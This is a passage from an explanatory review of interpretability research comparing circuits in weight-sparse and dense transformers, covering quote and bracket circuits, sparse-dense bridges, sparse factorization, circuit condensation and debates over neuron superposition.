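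The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they trained on the same text, and the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. Comparing OpenAI's model with Pythia-70m is less informative, because Python is more regular than general text and may be easier to write rules for. Testing one of the dense code models that OpenAI released would show how much of the 15% comes from sparsity.

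Dense models are also at a disadvantage because removing a single weight rarely changes their loss much, so noise dominates the score. When the text was redrawn, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights was stable in the sparse models, compared with 47% in the dense model Pythia-70m. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test.

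The test text may have lowered the rate for OpenAI's model. OpenAI hasn't released its training data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss on CodeParrot is 2.34 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 10% for the correct token. OpenAI's scaling models had losses of about 0.9 to 1.3 on code like their training data. CodeParrot is still much closer to the training data than English stories, on which the model's loss is 3.70.

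*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes work on one of OpenAI's sparse models for Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models. Existing collections of Python code contained many words the model had never learned, which made its strongest activations impossible to interpret, so the researchers simplified the code before looking for patterns. They label positive and negative activations separately because both can carry meaning. In one example from an MLP block, the strongest positive activations are on `for` and the strongest negative ones are on `sorted`. These aren't opposites in the way that single and double quotes are, so a single label would have missed one of them. The paper warns that the work isn't fully validated.

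### The quote neurons outside the quote task

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't name the OpenAI model they tested, but their quote neurons are the ones in the quote circuit, which comes from csp_yolo1. The study describes only one OpenAI model, so its other results, including the 15% rate and the estimate that 99% of weights are zero, probably come from csp_yolo1 too. If so, the comparison with the scaling models is the only evidence of how sparse csp_yolo2 is.

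The two input weights that the quote circuit uses pass easily on ordinary code, with scores of 0.99 for the weight from channel 207 and 0.98 for the one from channel 205. The neurons' other inputs, which the circuit leaves out, mostly concern quotes too:

| Neuron | Input channel | In the circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 863 (double quotes) | 207 | yes | 0.99 |
| 863 | 864 | no | 1.00 |
| 863 | 463 | no | 1.00, but its effect is too small to measure reliably |
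| 863 | 294 | no | 0.00 |
| 2790 (single quotes) | 205 | yes | 0.98 |
| 2790 | 180 | no | 0.93 |
| 2790 | 316 | no | 0.34 |

The rules for the extra inputs refer to quote marks in dictionaries, lists and docstrings (the triple-quoted descriptions at the top of Python functions). These weights probably help the neurons recognize strings that don't open after a parenthesis. If so, much of what the nine-edge circuit leaves out of these neurons involves the same concept, and their labels still describe them well outside the task. This is better evidence than the samples for channel 83, because the rules were tested on predicting effects on new text.

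On ordinary code, one weight in the quote circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while a string is unfinished. The task doesn't test this effect.

A rule for this weight has to use earlier tokens. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed rules to use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, but when rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best score rose to +0.83. This makes sense because a double quote looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, and only the preceding code shows which it is.

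A negative score means that restoring the weight where the rule applies makes predictions worse than leaving it out. The weight helps at some tokens and hurts at others, and the rule applies at the wrong ones. The gap between the two scores is somewhat exaggerated, because a rule that applied to one irrelevant token would score about zero. The −0.98 is the best score among the rules the language model proposed, not the best possible score for a rule about the current token. Even zero would be far below the 0.75 needed to pass.

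### When a weight matters and what it computes

A rule can predict exactly where a weight matters without explaining what it does there. The rule "inside a double-quoted string" would fit a weight that helps close the string, one that delays closing it, and one that predicts the next word inside it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this limit. Understanding a circuit also requires knowing the sign of each weight and what later parts do with the result.

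A weight with a clear role can also fail their test. Most of the rules concern one token or its immediate neighbours, and the format makes it hard to describe anything that depends on a long stretch of code. Channel 1249 in the bracket circuit holds an average over the whole text so far, so a weight that reads it could easily fail even if the researchers' account is right. The reported rates also cover only MLP weights, whereas the bracket and variable-type circuits consist mainly of attention heads. The study therefore supports the account of the first half of the quote circuit but provides little evidence about the other two circuits.

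Looking at single weights can also reveal detail missing from a neuron's label. Another neuron in OpenAI's model fires mostly on numbers, so "detects digits" accurately describes when it fires. But the neuron combines several narrower detectors, since some of its nine input weights have rules for one-digit numbers and others have rules for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

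OpenAI's models limit activations as well as weights, so the sparse weights may not be the only cause of the clean nodes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested sparse activations alone by training five-layer models with ordinary dense weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block can be active at a given token.

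OpenAI researchers measured how well a language model could describe 100 random neurons. The language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text where it was most active, then used that description to sort 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active or silent. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse activations | 86.6% |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 66.7% |
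| Dense, same loss | 60.5% |

Having more neurons helped a little, but limiting how many could be active helped much more. The active examples in the test are more likely to come from text where the neuron fires strongly, so the test could miss a second meaning that appears only at weaker levels.

These results show that clean neurons don't require sparse weights, though they don't test OpenAI's circuits. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size in their models, while too much made it worse. With sparser weights, they could also leave more activations nonzero before nodes started to mix concepts.

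Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of their sparse MLP blocks to see how mixed meanings arise. They trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to copy the output of the sparse block, which had 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to "they" before a verb, "own" before a part of the body, and "upon" before an expression of time. Someone who studied that neuron only on sentences about body parts would find a clear meaning but miss most of what it does.

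## Whether dense models use the same mechanisms

Weight-sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, so their circuits would be most useful if dense models solved the same problems in the same way. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers of all sizes share some basic circuits, which researchers could learn to recognize in sparse models and then look for in large dense ones. Dense models make the same mistake as sparse ones on long nested lists, though possibly for different reasons. To connect the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to work alongside a dense one.

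### Training a sparse model beside a dense one

The researchers start with an existing dense model and leave its weights unchanged. Before each attention block and each MLP block, a bridge translates between the dense model's residual stream and that of a new sparse model. Each bridge consists of a learned encoder and decoder. The encoder converts dense activations into sparse ones, using a linear map and a step that keeps only the largest values. The linear decoder converts them back.

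The sparse model still learns to predict Python code, but three extra loss terms tie it to the dense model. Let $h_i^{d}$ and $h_i^{s}$ be the dense and sparse activations at location $i$, $f_i$ the encoder and $g_i$ the decoder. The first term penalizes bad translations in either direction, using a squared error scaled to the size of the activations:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\big)$$

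The other two terms use mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. If $S_i$ and $D_i$ stand for the rest of the sparse and dense models after location $i$, and $y^{d}$ is the dense model's normal prediction, the terms are

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Ideally, Gao and colleagues would train on every mixture of sparse and dense blocks. Two four-layer models have eight blocks each, which makes 256 mixtures. The loss covers only the 16 runs that switch models once.

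This training pushes the sparse model to reach similar intermediate results at the same depth as the dense one, so any resemblance between them is partly a result of the training. The bridges constrain each block's input and output but not how the block computes one from the other, so a dense block could use hundreds of neurons for a step that takes two in the sparse model.

### Steering the dense model through a bridge

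Gao and colleagues tested whether changing one channel in the sparse model could tell them how to change the dense model's behaviour. They pruned the sparse model on a task and chose a node by hand that mattered to the circuit and had a clear meaning. They then measured how that node's activation differed between the two prompts in a pair, and translated the difference into a change to the dense model's activations. For a prompt with a double quote, the change at token $t$ is

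$$\Delta_t=\alpha\,\big(x_t^{\text{single}}-x_t^{\text{double}}\big)\,w$$

where $x_t$ is the sparse channel's activation and $w$ is the bridge's row for that channel, with one number for each dense residual channel. The steering strength $\alpha$ goes from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). Because the bridges learn from activations before normalization, while the nodes are reads after it, the researchers also rescale $w$ to correct for the different sizes of the two residual streams.

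The first experiment used the quote task, with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse one. The sparse model's circuit resembled the nine-edge quote circuit. The researchers chose a channel that acts as a quote type classifier and is read by the final attention block. As they moved this channel towards its single-quote value on a prompt containing a double-quoted string, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply.

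The second experiment used `while_return_true`, a task in which a colon should follow `while True` and a new line should follow `return True`. A second sparse model, bridged to the same dense model, has a channel that the final MLP block reads. This channel is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. On code ending in `return True`, steering this channel towards its `while True` value raised the dense model's probability of predicting a colon, but less steeply than steering raised the probability in the quote experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that steering partly edited the dense model's information about how the line should end.

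The effect may be weaker because the change appears to alter only the final MLP block's input, so anything that earlier blocks have written to the residual stream still reaches the final matrix. If the dense model's prediction of a new line is largely determined by then, changing the MLP's input can only partly reverse it. The sparse model may also spread this information over several channels, and the researchers steered only one.

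The quote result shows that the dense model has information about the quote type at that depth and uses it to choose its answer. It is much weaker evidence about the circuit, and that evidence comes from one channel being enough to change the answer. Because the decoder is linear, the changes for all the sparse channels add up to roughly the real difference between the dense model's activations on the two prompts. Adding that whole difference would give the final attention block nearly the same input as a single-quoted string. If that block is the one that moves the quote type to the last token, this should change the answer however the dense model works.

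But the steering result may mostly reflect the sparse model's structure. If the sparse model keeps the quote type in a single channel, the bridge has to translate that channel into the dense model's representation of quote type for the mixed runs to predict well. Steering would work just as well if the dense model computed the type with fifty neurons, stored it across 300 channels and read it with five attention heads.

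Researchers would have to examine the steps before and after the steered activation to show that the circuits match. They could check, for example, whether the dense model's final attention block finds the opening mark with a nearly constant query, and whether it confuses old quote marks with new ones in the same situations as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call their bridge results preliminary. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on only a narrow set of texts, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would need much less computation than explaining everything the frontier model does.

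### Tokens that both kinds of model find hard

Gao and colleagues also found broader evidence that sparse and dense models behave alike. The two kinds of model have strongly correlated losses on individual tokens, about as strongly as two dense models trained with different random seeds. Forcing most of the weights to zero therefore seems to have little more effect on which tokens a model predicts poorly than changing the seed does.

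Correlation between two models' per-token losses is weak evidence that they use the same mechanisms, because much of a token's difficulty comes from the text. Any competent model will have a low loss on the colon after `else` and a high loss on an arbitrary number in a list. If such shared differences between tokens accounted for 90% of the variance in each model's loss, the two models' losses would have a correlation of 0.9 even if the remaining 10% were unrelated.

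A more useful comparison would first subtract the part of each model's loss that a simple third model, such as one that uses only the last few tokens, can predict. If the remaining losses were still correlated, that would suggest that sparse and dense models share strengths and weaknesses that the simple model doesn't account for. Even then, different circuits could produce the same weakness.

### Splitting dense weights into sparse factors

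Yan and colleagues try to get small circuits from dense models without training a sparse one from scratch. They approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ as a product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. This creates a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and its outputs. Each unit reads a few inputs through a column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through a row of $B$. They update one factor at a time, keeping the number of nonzero entries within a fixed limit. They fit the product to $W$'s outputs on a small sample of real activations, to avoid using connections on inputs the model rarely sees.

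The method then ranks the units by attribution, keeps the highest-ranked ones and freezes the rest at their average values. It works on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which is far too large for weight-sparse training.

To compare directly with OpenAI's approach, researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small and trained a weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights.

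| Model | Nonzero weights | Training or calibration tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 26.77 million | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 26.77 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 26.77 million | 2.884 billion | 3.45 |

Fine-tuning changed only the values of the nonzero entries, not their positions. The two final models predict text equally well, although the factorized one used about 140 times fewer training tokens. That figure excludes GPT-2's own training text, so the saving applies only when a trained dense model already exists, as is usually the case.

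The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of the four tasks, choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. On the other two, completing Python docstrings and identifying an indirect object, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuits hardly reduced its score and sometimes raised it. The factorized model's circuits passed this necessity test on all four tasks.

That comparison is unfair to OpenAI's method in several ways. About 68% of the sparse model's weights are zero, compared with roughly 99% or more in OpenAI's, and it has no limit on activations. It is also no wider than GPT-2 Small, whereas Gao and colleagues used extra width to reduce circuit size without losing capability. Yan and colleagues choose units by attribution, which Gao and colleagues found much worse than learned masks. The result shows that sparse factors are a low-compute alternative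 to moderately sparse training, but not that they match csp_yolo1 or csp_yolo2.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether any way of splitting a matrix into units would work as well as the sparse factorization. Two exact factorizations with dense factors needed more edges to reach the same performance. Part of the difference is automatic, since every unit in a dense factorization connects to every input and output.

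The new units are sometimes readable. In a circuit for choosing a later year, four of the six highest-ranked units that the researchers inspected responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. This suggests that a sparser circuit can describe a dense model's computation once someone finds suitable units. But the units come from an approximation, and in the full GPT-2 replacement it needed retraining before it predicted text well. No one looked for the quote, bracket or variable-type circuits among these units.

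### Retraining a model to concentrate a behaviour

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) modifies the dense model in rounds. Each round ranks the connections between the model's parts, cuts the weakest 30%, and trains a small set of added weights so that the reduced model reproduces the original's predictions. If accuracy on the task falls by more than five percentage points, or general prediction gets more than 5% worse, the procedure undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

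Across four behaviours in eight models, this procedure gave smaller circuits than the best established search of unchanged models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without retraining, the same procedure gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32. Most of the reduction therefore comes from retraining rather than from a better search.

These edges connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so their count can't be compared with the quote circuit's nine individual weights. The results suggest that dense models spread a behaviour over more parts than necessary. Circuits for repeating earlier text shrank about 18-fold, but those for Python docstrings, the closest of the four behaviours to OpenAI's tasks, shrank only 2.7-fold.

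A retrained circuit could reach the original's predictions in a different way. Senthil Kumar tested this on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that identifies indirect objects. The condensed version used 24 attention heads, 17 of which had a documented role, but it lacked other parts of the published mechanism. In the unchanged model, a circuit needed 61 heads to reach the same accuracy, and 36 of them had no documented role. Condensation seems to keep part of the original mechanism and discard much of the rest. Sparse training may do something similar from the start, in which case OpenAI's circuits would resemble the core of a dense model's mechanism without its many additional parts.

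### Are dense neurons as mixed as people thought?

The case for sparse training depends on the idea that the parts of a dense model are too mixed to read directly. Several studies in 2026 challenged this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from the MLP neurons of dense models are as sparse as those built from the features learned by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for untangling activations.

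In October, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped establish the older view. Researchers took one famous neuron in an image model as a sign of superposition because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. On this account, a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

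The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available dense model. The estimates are for "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron with two unrelated meanings, such as the one for `for` and `sorted` in OpenAI's sparse model, can therefore count as two poles with one job each.

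In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing it with 90%, which thezvi warns against, but the standard for counting a neuron as understood has probably changed too.

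Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. By contrast, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) still treats mixed neurons as a main obstacle to reading a model's weights, because a neuron's contribution depends on context.

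*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, helps reconcile these views by separating what makes a neuron fire from how it affects the output. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely for both. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

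This complicates the earlier finding that far fewer weights in dense models than in sparse ones follow a simple rule for when they matter. A weight serving the "John" neuron might well follow no such rule, even though the neuron has a consistent effect. The dense models tested were also very small, and Cammarata reports that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. Sparse training could therefore have less of an advantage in large models than it appears to have in small ones.

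Even with cleaner neurons, dense circuits would still be large. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A dense circuit can have readable parts and still be far larger than a sparse one, so these findings are consistent with the 16-fold gap in circuit size. A reader can follow the quote circuit's nine weights one by one, but knowing that a dense neuron detects double quotes doesn't reveal which of its many weights make it do so.

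The findings also cover only MLP neurons, but the bracket and variable-type circuits rely on attention heads and residual channels. Even if most neurons in a dense model are interpretable, its attention heads and residual channels may still be hard to understand.

Researchers could look for the quote mechanism directly in the dense code models that OpenAI released. They could search the early MLP blocks for neurons that respond to only one type of opening mark, then check whether a later attention head copies their output from that mark to the end of the string. If changing those neurons changed which closing quote the model produced, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than steering through a bridge.
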